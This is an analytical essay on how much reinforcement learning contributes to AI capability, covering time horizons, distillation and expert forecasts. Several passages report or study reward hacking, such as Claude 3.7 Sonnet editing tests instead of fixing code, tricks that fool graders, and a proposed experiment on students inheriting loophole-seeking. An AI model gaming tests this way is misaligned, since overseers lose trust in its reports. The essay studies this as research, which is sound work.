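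Training on a task with a flawed scoring rule can do more harm than good. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes edited the tests instead of fixing the code, and Patel and AJ credit Anthropic with reducing such behavior in Claude 4 through better environments, clearer rewards and monitoring. Suppose a model solves a task honestly in 5% of attempts and tricks the grader in 2%. If RL makes every attempt pass but keeps the ratio of honest solutions to tricks the same, 29% of the trained model's passes will be tricks. On a harder task, where honest success drops to 0.5% and the trick still works 2% of the time, the figure is 80%. Long tasks may therefore need much more reliable scoring than short ones.

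OpenAI trained Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, on a mix of checkable tasks and tasks that another model graded against a rubric. Patel and AJ think rubrics open many domains to RL, though they acknowledge that rewards are more volatile in those domains.

Models may not carry skills over to real work, however many environments developers build. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026) asked three researchers what technical obstacle could keep AI from transforming the world by 2036. Beren Millidge, of the AI company Zyphra, said models might become extremely good at everything people put into a benchmark or an environment but still fall short in the real world. He considers this unlikely, because RL already generalises to some extent in practice. Patel and AJ give the example of o3, which can work out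 where someone took a photograph although OpenAI did not explicitly train it to.

### What agentic RL has added

To isolate RL's contribution to long tasks, one would test a base model before and after RL with the same tools and token limit. The closest comparison among leading models is between o3 and GPT-5, which share a base by SemiAnalysis's account. METR initially measured o3's time horizon at about 90 minutes, while *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper that introduced time horizons, gives 110 minutes. GPT-5 reached 137 minutes less than four months after o3. Post-training on the same base thus lengthened the horizon by a quarter to a half, which corresponds to a doubling time of between 6 and 12 months. RL was probably a large part of this, but the comparison doesn't separate it from fine-tuning or from any extra training of the base.

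That is a solid gain, but smaller than some people expected. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) wrote that there had been fairly compelling arguments for much faster progress, perhaps an 8-hour horizon by August 2025, if companies greatly scaled up RL. Companies did scale up RL, but he saw no very large jump. He estimated that horizons doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 historically.

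Growth has since become faster still. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, which is tenfold growth a year. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The figure refers to how long the work takes a skilled person. METR fits a curve to each model's results,

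P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β (log t₅₀ − log t)))

where t is the time a person needs for the task and β is the steepness. The horizon is t₅₀, the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

Reanalysis has changed METR's time horizon trend less than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Counting people's failed attempts lengthened the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR found the trend somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks.

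Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that across 228 tasks and 26 models, 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with length. Extending the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. By ryan_greenblatt's doubling times, the frontier passed 30 minutes around the time OpenAI released o1. Later doublings have been harder but have still come faster, so the real acceleration is probably larger than the doubling times suggest.

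### Why the horizons don't identify a cause

An acceleration that begins with reasoning models suggests that RL contributed to it. But a horizon measures a finished model working with tools, so anything that improves the model can lengthen it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, combined with better reasoning and tool use. Pretraining and RL can each improve all of these.

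Small improvements in reliability can produce large changes in the horizon. If a model makes fatal mistakes at a constant rate per hour of human work, halving the rate doubles the horizon. For the horizon to grow from 1 hour to 27 hours, the chance of a fatal mistake in each hour would have to fall from 50% to 2.5%. The constant rate is a simplification, since GPT-5 failed some tasks every time, but it shows why horizons can grow so quickly. It doesn't explain what made the models more reliable. Better base models could account for part of the latest growth, since OpenAI's pretraining loss also fell much faster in 2026.

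The kinds of task on which models improved are better evidence of RL's contribution. METR's main suite consists of tasks that a program can score, which are also the kind on which RL works best. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises an MIT Technology Review article on METR's less checkable tasks. Models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. These results would be expected if RL had supplied much of the progress on checkable work, but also if pretraining text covered programming better than research judgment. Models are improving in the weaker areas too. Newer models such as Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier were clearly below it.

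The gap looks larger still in companies' own work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) converts models' ECI scores into METR-style horizons at 80% reliability and compares them with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. The converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Critics reply that the ECI may be a poor basis for the conversion and that some of the in-house tasks may be impossible. Real work also depends on knowledge of colleagues and old code that no benchmark supplies. The gap is therefore a reason not to extrapolate horizons to whole jobs, but it doesn't measure how narrow RL's gains are.

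### Working longer than in training

Ord's example assumes that a model has to practise on tasks as long as the ones it will do. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, argues that this is becoming less true. He distinguishes two kinds of model. The first benefits from more compute only up to the most it used on a task in training. If it trained with at most 100,000 tokens of reasoning, a million tokens would help it no more than 100,000 would. The second kind keeps improving beyond that limit, which he calls "compute extrapolation". Tillman thinks o1 and R1 were of the first kind, and that companies began to master compute extrapolation only in the past year, perhaps only in some domains.

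To keep a few unusually long training tasks from deciding the matter, he sets the limit N so that 99% of training compute goes to tasks that use at most N each. A model's ceiling is the multiple of N at which extra compute stops helping. Its slope p compares progress beyond N with the curve f fitted to performance below N:

performance at C = f(N) + p · (f(C) − f(N))

Suppose a model scores 50 at its limit of 100,000 tokens, and the earlier curve predicts 60 at a million. If it scores 55 at a million, p is 0.5. Tillman suspects that many ceilings are extremely high or don't exist, and expects better context management and larger teams of agents to improve both measures. Outsiders can't easily check this, because they don't know how much compute companies used per task in training.

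If he is right, developers can train on 100,000-token episodes instead of million-token ones, and the finished model could still work for a million tokens or more. This would cut the run in the table from 72 days to 7 and provide up to ten times as many bits per token. RL's influence on long tasks could then grow much faster than the compute used for RL, because habits reinforced in short episodes, such as checking work and keeping notes, would carry over to long ones.

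Tillman expects models to reach high performance more easily in mathematics and cybersecurity, where they can tell whether they are making progress, than in work where progress is hard to recognise. Some skills, such as noticing that a decision made six hours earlier was wrong, may also appear only in full-length tasks. A model trained only on short episodes would have to get those skills from its pretraining text or by generalising from short plans, and its training would never have tested its long plans against an outcome.

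## When RL-trained models write the next model's training data

A model can learn a long plan that an earlier model found through RL if a developer includes a record of that success in the later model's training text. The later model learns the plan by predicting the next token, as it does with the rest of the text. Its planning therefore comes from imitation, but the plan is in the text only because RL selected it for its outcome.

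### From one model's attempts to another's text

For example, a developer trains one model by RL on thousands of faults like the program crash on certain dates in February, until the model nearly always reproduces a crash before editing anything. The developer then has this model attempt a large set of tasks, keeps the attempts that pass the tests, and discards any that are malformed or reached the answer improperly. The developer trains a new model on the records of the remaining attempts, including the first model's reasoning and commands, either in mid-training or in the fine-tuning that follows. The new model can then be trained by RL too, and its successful attempts can become training data for the next model.

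Researchers call it distillation when one model learns to imitate another's outputs. Distillation from successful attempts and RL change the new model's parameters θ by similar formulas. If r(y) is 1 for an attempt y that passed and 0 for one that failed, the updates follow

copying: the average of r(y) · ∇θ log πθ(y) over the old model's attempts

RL: the average of r(y) · ∇θ log πθ(y) over the new model's attempts

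The outcome r(y) appears in both. But when the new model copies, the developer fixes the attempts before training starts, so the new model's own attempts can't earn a reward. On-policy distillation mixes the two, since the new model makes its own attempts but the teacher's scores replace r(y).

### How well copying works

When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it also fine-tuned much smaller Qwen and Llama models on R1's outputs, without using RL on them. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way did much better at competition mathematics than the same base model did after a long RL run of its own, because it could learn from reasoning that R1 had already found through RL. Later that year, *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) used RL to train teacher models, rewarding them directly for how well student models learned from their explanations. The students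 did better than models trained by RL on the task itself, even in fields that were new to the teachers.

Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026), in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, tested model-written records at an earlier stage. They mid-trained an NVIDIA model with 30 billion parameters, mostly on human software work such as code repositories and proposed changes. About a tenth of the text consisted of records of AI agents at work, drawn from a collection of over a million. One version left these out. Every version then had the same fine-tuning on 100 billion tokens:

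| Mid-training on 100 billion tokens | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7% | 55.9% | 22.9% |
| Without agent records | 60.5% | 57.1% | 18.5% |
| With agent records | 63.5% | 59.6% | 25.1% |

The agent records account for 3.0 of the 3.8 points gained on SWE-bench Verified. Results on Terminal-Bench, which tests work on a command line, were noisier. Singhal and colleagues had reserved their best records for fine-tuning, so these gains came from the remaining ones, some of which earlier teacher models had produced. The teachers had very probably been trained with RL, but records from teachers without RL training might have helped too, so the table measures the value of agent records rather than of outcome selection.

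Distillation passes on less of a teacher model's ability on unfamiliar tasks than on familiar ones. In *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) pretrained a small model on arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 operations, then used RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations to produce a teacher. They used on-policy distillation to train a student from the same base model. The student gained 93% to 96% of the teacher's improvement on problems with 11 to 14 operations, but only 76% to 86% on problems with 15 to 17, which neither model had trained on.

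With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, students reached 97% of their teachers' scores on familiar kinds of mathematics. On harder competitions, RL had lowered the teachers' scores to an average of 11.4 points below the base model's, and the students scored 8.6 points below it. Combining stronger teachers with broader training data removed the loss, so copying doesn't necessarily cause it.

### How common it is

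*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a frontier-scale model built largely this way. DeepSeek trained more than ten specialists, each by fine-tuning and then RL in its own field. Its previous model had then gone through a stage of RL on many fields together. For V4, DeepSeek replaced that stage entirely with on-policy distillation, in which the student minimises

L = Σ wᵢ · KL(π_student ‖ πᵢ)

where πᵢ is specialist i, wᵢ is its weight, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the student's probabilities and the specialist's. On a mathematics problem, the student learns from the mathematics specialist.

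Several other developers use the same method. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) lists twelve specialists and *Motif 3* (2026) lists seven. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists two, one for agentic work and one for helpfulness and safety. *OneReason Technical Report* (2026) merges skills from four fields. *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) uses RL-trained teachers to train a model small enough to run on a user's device.

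Model-written text is also common in mid-training. The models in *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) were mid-trained on about 60 billion tokens of it, with about 40% of the budget going to reasoning and 30% to code and agents. *ZGCM-1* (2026) reports 38 billion tokens of reasoning and 129,000 records of software work averaging about 46,000 tokens each. *MidTool* (2026) lists the developers of GLM and Tongyi DeepResearch among those that mid-train on agentic data. DeepSeek does too, but it removes automatically generated pages from its web data to reduce the risk of model collapse, in which models degrade by training on machine-written text.

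Some of this text records plans that nobody selected for having worked. *Understanding by Reconstruction* (2026), for example, starts from finished code repositories and has a model write out the steps that agents might have taken to build them.

Less is known about the closed companies. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, consider it obvious that these companies use synthetic data widely. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* quotes a SemiAnalysis claim that Anthropic held back Claude 3.5 Opus and used it to generate data and rewards for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Those models came before large-scale RL on reasoning, so outcome-based RL may have contributed little to that data.

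### What happens to RL's three shares

Training later models on an RL-trained model's outputs makes RL's share of compute look smaller. Suppose one RL run uses 100 units of compute, and ten later models learn from its successful attempts. Each later model uses 100 units for pretraining, 5 for training on those attempts and 10 for its own RL.

| RL counted for each later model | RL's share of its compute |
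|---|---|
| Only its own | 9% |
| Its own and a tenth of the earlier run | 16% |
| Its own and the whole earlier run | 51% |

The first row is what a developer would report for a single model, as with the published figures for Phi-4-reasoning and Nemotron. The second is a fair way to divide the compute, and the third counts everything required to produce that model. For DeepSeek-V4, the answer depends on whether one counts the specialists' RL as part of the final model's training. The compute used to generate the text can go uncounted. Patel and AJ reported in 2025 that at least one company was generating synthetic training data on chips that it kept for serving customers at peak hours and that would otherwise have been idle the rest of the time.

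Sharing the cost also weakens the economic case against RL. A run that would be too expensive for one model may be worthwhile if ten models learn from it. A developer at the frontier must still pay for the first search.

RL's share of the gain also falls if each training stage is credited with the improvement measured when it ends. In the NVIDIA experiment, this method would credit mid-training with the three points from agent records, even if RL had taught the teacher models most of what the records contain. A two-by-two comparison of base models before and after RL has the same weakness, because the better base's lead before RL may come partly from an earlier model's RL.

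Pretraining loss can mislead in the same way. Kaplan notes that it doesn't depend on RL, which is true of the model's own RL. But if the pretraining text includes an earlier model's successful debugging sessions, they may help the new model predict code, and RL will have helped lower the loss. Singhal and colleagues did see their models predict held-out code better after mid-training. Most of that text was human work, however, so the agent records may have contributed little. (Better prediction also turned out to be an unreliable guide to scores after fine-tuning.)

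So it's too early to credit the loop with the rapid fall in OpenAI's loss in 2026, especially since gw has a simpler explanation that doesn't involve it, a delayed increase in the scale of pretraining. The loop's effect could grow, though. In small experiments with public training sets and designs from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han found that better data made pretraining 12 times as efficient, while better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. They didn't test synthetic data. If human text runs short and successful attempts by RL-trained models replace it, some of the progress in pretraining will come from progress in RL.

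This loop can lower RL's visible share of compute and of the gain while increasing the share of the model's planning that originates in RL. In the February example, RL raised the share of attempts that begin by reproducing the crash from 5% to 90%. Suppose the next base model is trained on the successful attempts and begins this way 60% of the time before its own RL and 95% after. Its own RL accounts for 35 of those 95 points. But if nobody had scored either model's attempts, the figure would be about 5%, so scoring outcomes accounts for 90 points in total.

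### Do copied plans keep the character of outcome selection?

Solar's developers leave task rewards out of their distillation because each specialist had RL on them, so the reward is "already implicit" in its probabilities. A standard result supports this. Suppose RL maximises the average reward minus β times the divergence from the base model. The best possible teacher is then

π_teacher(y) = π_base(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

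where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives

r(y) = β · log(π_teacher(y) / π_base(y)) + β · log Z

The last term is the same for every attempt at a task, so anyone with both models could work out which attempts earned more reward. If a pass earns 1 and β is 0.2, RL multiplies the odds of passing by e⁵, or about 148, which raises a 5% success rate to 89%. A student that matches this teacher exactly will also pass 89% of the time, although nobody ran a test during its training. It will also use the teacher's tricks equally often, including any that RL made more common because they passed.

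Real runs only approximate this, and filters can change what the student learns. Singhal and colleagues removed records in which an agent had found the solution in the repository's history or on the internet. RL would have rewarded these attempts, but copying lets developers reject successful plans before the next model learns them. However, developers can reject only what they recognise as improper, and an effective plan that no person would have thought of may look acceptable.

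The opposing view is that copying filtered text is still imitation, because the student isn't directly rewarded for results. Motif's developers switch off grading during distillation. If the student then finds a new way to fool the tests, training reinforces it only if the teacher would have done the same.

Filtering alone also selects only weakly between plans that work about equally well. If one opening leads to a fix 65% of the time and another 60%, keeping only the successes multiplies the first opening's odds by 1.08 per round. Starting from 1% of attempts, it would need about 57 rounds to reach half of attempts. Selection is much stronger on hard tasks. If honest work passes 2% of the time and a shortcut always passes, one round multiplies the shortcut's odds by 50.

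Experiments suggest that training directly on outcomes adds gains beyond those from distillation alone. In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026), ordinary distillation from four specialists soon levelled off near their average score. A method that also used task results beat each specialist in that specialist's field and finished 14 points above their average. That method is meant for students that can surpass their teachers, so rewards may well add less where the specialists are as strong as Solar's.

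In *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026), researchers mid-trained a model on up to 16 different approaches to each problem, without examples that explicitly combined them. Another model then judged one solution to each of the 30 AIME 2024 problems and found combined approaches in 7 solutions before RL and 17 after. *R³* (2026) describes a similar change in a model that reasons about robot tasks. Mid-training made the model's reasoning short and reliable, and RL then added explicit planning.

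Each view seems partly right. The plans a student model copies from its teacher were still selected by outcome, so Cohen and Hutter's argument that imitation is safe doesn't cover them, because the student is no longer imitating people. How quickly new plans of this kind appear depends mainly on how much RL developers still do. If a company repeatedly trains new models on the output of old ones, with another round of RL in each generation, its base models could end up with plans that look much less human than its latest RL run would suggest.

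An experiment could test whether students copy more than the plans they see. A developer would train a teacher by RL on tasks with a known loophole, delete every record that uses it, and train a student on the rest. A control student would train on equally competent records that didn't come from outcome-based selection, perhaps reconstructed from finished software. Both students would face tasks with a different loophole. If the first student exploited it more often than the control, it would have learned a general tendency to pursue the score, and deleting the bad examples wouldn't have been enough to prevent that. If the two behaved alike, the first student would probably have copied only the plans.

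Researchers could also change a task so that the copied plan stops working, and compare how quickly student and teacher abandon it. If the teacher adapts and the student carries on, the student has copied the steps without learning to respond to results as the teacher does. The weaker transfer that Wang and colleagues found on longer problems may reflect such a difference, but they measured accuracy, and a student can pursue the right answer just as its teacher would and still miss it.

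## Expert forecasts and how they have fared

Researchers have argued publicly about RL's future since early 2025. Some expect learning from outcomes to overtake learning from text. Others expect RL to become unaffordable, or see it as a way to bring out what pretraining already taught. Few give dates or numbers. A forecaster can also be right about how much compute RL will get and wrong about how much capability that compute will produce, so those claims need separate scores. Many forecasters work for companies that would profit if they were right.

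### Forecasts that RL will take over

In April 2025, David Silver of Google DeepMind, who led the work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (RL), made the most sweeping prediction. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, they argued that high-quality human data was running out, and that agents would replace it with data from their own actions, which would eventually far exceed it in quantity. Their example was DeepMind's AlphaProof, which started from about 100,000 formal proofs by people and generated about 100 million more through RL. They expected agents to learn continuously over years and to reason in ways that people don't. In effect, they were forecasting that agents would stop planning in ways learned by imitating people and instead plan in ways selected for their outcomes.

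Sutton wants agents that never stop learning from their own experience, which is quite different from today's RL on language models. He has co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build them. According to *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the notes to a Sequoia Capital podcast, he thinks language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence. He and Javed, his co-founder, call synthetic data "a big mistake", because the world is far more complex than any simulator and agents must constantly update their picture of it. More RL in artificial environments would therefore only partly vindicate him.

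Mechanize, a startup that sells RL environments, predicted in July 2025 that RL would soon have its "GPT-3 moment". In 2020 GPT-3 had shown that a model trained on enough varied text could pick up new tasks from a few examples. Mechanize expected training across thousands of varied environments to produce agents that adapt just as quickly. It estimated that spending as much on RL as on pretraining would require tasks that would take a person about 10,000 years in total. It put R1's mathematics problems at about six years, so the supply of tasks would have to grow some 1,700-fold.

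The companies that train frontier models have mostly forecast steady returns. When OpenAI launched o3 in April 2025, it said that large-scale RL showed the same trend as pretraining, with more compute bringing better performance. Anthropic's Dario Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that scores were rising with the logarithm of RL training on a wide range of tasks, not only in mathematics competitions. Both companies raise money to buy compute, so they have a financial interest in such forecasts. Their claim is compatible with Ord's pessimism, because a straight line on a logarithmic axis means that each further step takes ten times as much compute as the one before. Ord and Amodei could agree on the shape of the curve but disagree about its slope and how many more steps anyone can afford.

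John Schulman made a more modest forecast in May 2024, when he led OpenAI's post-training team and so had some say in whether the forecast came true. He told Dwarkesh Patel that the split of compute heavily favoured pretraining, and that he expected OpenAI to put more into post-training, partly because a model's own output was becoming better than most of what it could imitate on the web. OpenAI released o1 four months later.

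### Forecasts that RL will run short

Ord predicted in October 2025 that cheap RL scaling would end after perhaps one more tenfold increase. *How well does RL scale* closes with the broader worry that developers might have lost the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence, because Ord thought that pretraining had stalled and that RL was close to its practical limit. Ord is an academic with no obvious commercial interest in the answer.

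In the same month Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who was then running an education startup, criticised the way RL learns in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He compared outcome-based RL to sucking supervision through a straw. A model works for minutes and receives one grade, which training applies to every step, including the wrong turns. A person, he said, would review which parts had gone well. He doubted that a second model could easily grade each step, because the model being trained soon finds nonsense that the grader scores highly. He also said that the methods before RL were worse. He expected that new ways of learning would be needed, and thought that really capable agents would take about a decade.

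### Pachocki's case for prediction

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, sees prediction as the main source of new abilities. He calls pretraining the training of a compressor, which is literally accurate because a program that gives the right token a probability p can store that token in −log₂ p bits. Dividing the pretraining loss by ln 2 (0.693) therefore gives the average number of bits per token. GPT-4's loss of 0.91 corresponds to 1.31 bits. The first OpenAI model to produce groundbreaking mathematics had a loss of 0.76, or 1.10 bits. A better predictor has found more of the regularities in the text, and he thinks RL, tools and long reasoning mostly make use of what it has found.

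Pachocki goes further in a passage that Davidmanheim (2026) quotes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. He says that surprising new capabilities emerge mainly through progress on compression, and that more transformative ones should appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, almost exactly one bit per token, although he doesn't know what they will be. OpenAI would get there from 0.76 in five or six months at the pace Cotra and Denain measured after February 2026, or in about three years at the pace of the preceding years.

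Overfeed.news reports that Pachocki also thinks an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027. Lorica adds that he expects AI to contribute to them. OpenAI has an interest in this account because its pretraining loss has been falling fast lately. Pachocki concedes, though, that publishing the figures also helps its competitors.

### The view that pretraining and RL will grow together

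The best case for this view comes from a discussion Dwarkesh Patel hosted in September 2026 with Schulman (now chief scientist at Thinking Machines), Millidge (chief technology officer at Zyphra) and Charlie O'Neill (head of model training at Baseten). All three work for companies that build models or help others train them.

According to *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, 张's Chinese summary of the discussion, O'Neill said that RL changes a model's parameters very little, so it preserves general abilities better than hundreds of small rounds of fine-tuning or distillation but can add little new knowledge. Millidge said that training built on one base model eventually saturates, which is why developers keep going back to train new bases. If they are right, a developer that stopped RL would leave much of each base's ability unused, but its RL progress would slow if it stopped improving its bases.

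Millidge also said that mid-training on large amounts of synthetic reasoning takes a model to 80% of where it ends up after RL. Earlier RL-trained models very probably wrote much of that reasoning, so the remaining 20% probably understates RL's contribution.

O'Neill described how progress can look smooth even when learning on individual tasks is abrupt. During RL, a model's success rate on a single task may jump from 0.5% to 90%. The average across dozens of tasks rises steadily because these jumps happen at different times. The rise would continue only as long as new tasks kept coming within reach, and a better base model would bring more tasks within reach.

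O'Neill was less sure that today's architecture plus RL can keep improving indefinitely. Moore's law looked like one smooth curve but depended on many separate inventions, and he suggested that AI progress might likewise need a new invention that today's models can't supply. Schulman was more optimistic, and estimated that AI would take three to four years to surpass the best human experts at all intellectual work done on a computer.

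Patel himself had argued in October 2025, in a reply to Sutton on the Dwarkesh Podcast, that imitation is "just short horizon RL", with episodes one token long. The mathematics mostly bears him out. Suppose a model guesses the next token and earns a reward of 1 if it matches the token x in the text. The expected policy gradient is

∇θ p(x) = p(x) · ∇θ log p(x)

Ordinary pretraining follows the gradient ∇θ log p(x), which points in the same direction as the RL gradient. The RL gradient is smaller by a factor of p(x), so learning is extremely slow for tokens with low predicted probability. But the rewarded token is whatever a person wrote next, so describing pretraining as RL doesn't make it select plans that work. Patel expected language models to reach artificial general intelligence first (AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work) and then to build successors along Sutton's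 lines. On that forecast, pretraining is the main source of capability until about the time people stop doing the research.

### Scoring the forecasts

| Forecast | Made | Horizon | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silver and Sutton: experience dwarfs human data | April 2025 | None | Human text remains the main source of new ability |
| OpenAI and Amodei: steady returns to RL | April 2025 and February 2026 | None | Scores flatten even with fresh, harder tasks |
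| Mechanize: varied RL teaches fast adaptation | July 2025 | "Soon" | Models with thousands of environments stay weak outside them |
| Ord: cheap RL scaling ends | October 2025 | One more tenfold step, later one or two | Large gains from several more tenfold steps at little extra cost |
| Karpathy: one final grade teaches too little | October 2025 | About a decade | Final grades alone produce fully capable agents |
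| Schulman, Millidge and O'Neill: RL needs better bases | September 2026 | None for this claim | RL on one old base keeps pace with the frontier for years |
| Pachocki: new abilities come from lower loss | November 2026 | 2027, or a loss of 0.68–0.70 | Loss reaches 0.68 and nothing surprising appears |

The forecasts about compute have done well. Schulman was right that post-training would get a larger share of compute, and Amodei was right in January 2025 that RL spending would soon reach hundreds of millions of dollars and more. SemiAnalysis estimates that post-training and RL now take more than half of Anthropic's and OpenAI's compute, which costs billions of dollars a year.

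Ord was right that the period when RL could be scaled up with little added compute would end, since RL compute has caught up with pretraining compute in some models. Lambert, who trains open models, said in November 2026 that frontier post-training was coming to require more resources than many researchers have, much as pretraining had by early 2023.

Silver and Sutton's prediction has come only partly true. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per model parameter, and training on it takes about 6. A token of experience therefore takes about 8 FLOP per parameter, compared with 6 for a token of human text, so a model with equal RL and pretraining compute has generated about three-quarters as many tokens as it was pretrained on. That is a lot of experience, but it doesn't dwarf the human data. SemiAnalysis estimates that post-training will take about eight times as much compute as pretraining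 in late 2026, but if RL uses chips as inefficiently as R1-Zero seems to have done, the two would still use roughly equal FLOP.

Forecasts about capability are harder to judge, but Ord's broader worry has fared badly. In October 2025 it was reasonable to say that OpenAI's pretraining had stalled, because its models' loss had barely changed since GPT-4. The loss then began falling about seven times as fast, and Raschka welcomed the figures as the first confirmation from a closed company that pretraining hasn't plateaued. Meanwhile, the time horizons METR measures have been growing about tenfold a year.

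But Ord's claim was about compute, and much of the progress, especially at Anthropic, seems to have come from better methods. The mistake was to expect the methods to stay fixed. Better methods can raise capability even if the return on compute for a given method is as poor as Ord thought.

Progress during the years when OpenAI's loss was flat gives some support to OpenAI's and Amodei's forecasts, since Mowshowitz credits it to post-training and reasoning models. Nostalgebraist finds roughly straight trends after each company's acceleration, as one would also expect if returns were steady. Neither observation separates the effect of RL from other causes, and the companies haven't published the RL curves that would. From early 2026 OpenAI's pretraining was also improving quickly, so the latest gains are a better fit for the view that pretraining and RL will both grow than for the view that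 RL will take over.

Capability rose steeply from GPT-4o to o3 during those flat years, and this is the hardest evidence for Pachocki to explain. He can reply that RL only harnessed abilities that GPT-4o's base model already had, and some experiments on small models support him. But that reply makes his thesis a claim about where abilities originate, which comparing loss with benchmark scores cannot refute. His claim that surprising new capabilities emerge mainly through lower loss is easier to test, and o3 looks like a counterexample unless one decides afterwards that its abilities weren't surprising.

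His forecast for a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 would also be more impressive if it named a capability, because models are improving so fast that something new will probably turn up in any window of five or six months. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-time writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

Karpathy accurately described how GRPO learns but underestimated how much it would achieve. In the 2026 discussion, Millidge gave the scarcity of feedback as one reason RL had done better than people expected, because a single grade contains no incidental wording for the model to learn. Still, developers have moved somewhat toward Karpathy's view. DeepSeek, for example, ended V4's training with token-by-token distillation from RL-trained specialists.

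Mechanize's forecast has not yet been settled. Anthropic now has the thousands of environments it described, but Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are hard to check, where broad adaptation should also show up. No leading developer is known to sell the continuously learning agents that Silver and Sutton described. The closest example in 张's account is Cursor's Composer, which the company re-evaluates every five hours and redeploys if it has improved.

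Schulman pointed to a change that no one in the table had forecast. RL has narrowed what models write, so they reuse the same themes and character names in fiction. Many open-weight models also sound alike because their developers distilled Claude. If planning narrows similarly, RL will make models' plans more alike before it makes them especially different from people's plans.

### Numbers for RL's share

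No known survey or forecasting question puts a number on RL's share of frontier AI capability. In *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain*, Lambert (2026) says he and Denain, who leads Epoch AI's insights team, both remain very uncertain about where the field is heading.

The figures people give measure things other than outcome-based RL's share of capability, and they are too different from one another to average. Mowshowitz writes that pretraining loss misses "at least half the picture", but that half includes everything after pretraining. Ivanov's 52% for open-weight models is equally broad. Sutton's quarter refers to how much of intelligence language models capture, and Millidge's 80% refers to how far one model has come when its own RL begins.

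A useful forecasting question would need a precisely defined quantity, such as the number of points a named model's capability index would fall if its developer had skipped outcome-based RL and kept everything else the same, including the limit on output tokens. Only the developer could resolve the question, by running the comparison and publishing the result.

### How a limit on pretraining loss would change RL's share

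All these forecasts assume that developers can choose whatever training mix they like. Pachocki has proposed that developers agree on shared limits, based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor AI well enough. For instance, he suggests waiting until there is a successor to monitoring models through their visible reasoning.

Kaplan objects that such a limit on pretraining would lead companies to put more effort into RL, which he thinks may carry a greater risk of misalignment. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), Anthropic's evidence is that flawed environments, among the thousands it trains on, contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan calls the evidence for this greater risk preliminary. He also points out that a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 was more capable.

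Anthropic has its own reason to oppose a single limit on loss per token. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's tokenizer divides text into more tokens per word, which lowers the loss per token. Anthropic's models would therefore appear closer to the limit than OpenAI's, regardless of their ability. Ivanov avoids this problem by adjusting perplexity for the tokenizer, and regulators could do the same.

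The simple model behind Nesov's best mix gives a rough estimate of the effect on RL. Suppose a developer's training compute grows fourfold a year, but a limit freezes its pretraining compute, so all the new compute goes to RL. The last three columns compare the resulting progress with what the same budget would have achieved without the limit.

| Powers of ten of RL that match one of pretraining | RL's compute share before the limit | After one year | After two years | Pace in year one | Pace in year two | Pace in the long run |
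|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (Ord) | 25% | 81% | 95% | 46% | 28% | 25% |
| 1.5 | 40% | 85% | 96% | 62% | 44% | 40% |

RL immediately accounts for 100% of the gain, because nothing else in the model can improve. The gain shrinks, then shrinks further in the second year, when the developer can no longer multiply its RL many times over just by redirecting new compute. If Ivanov's 52% carried over to closed models, it would imply a pace close to the first year's. But his data come from developers that were free to improve both RL and the rest of the model, so we can't tell from them whether the pace would drop later.

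The table omits three factors. Under a limit on loss, pretraining compute could still fall, because better methods would reach the permitted loss with fewer FLOP and leave more for RL. Developers would also keep improving RL itself, which would speed up progress. But if Millidge is right, RL would eventually saturate on a base model that isn't allowed to improve.

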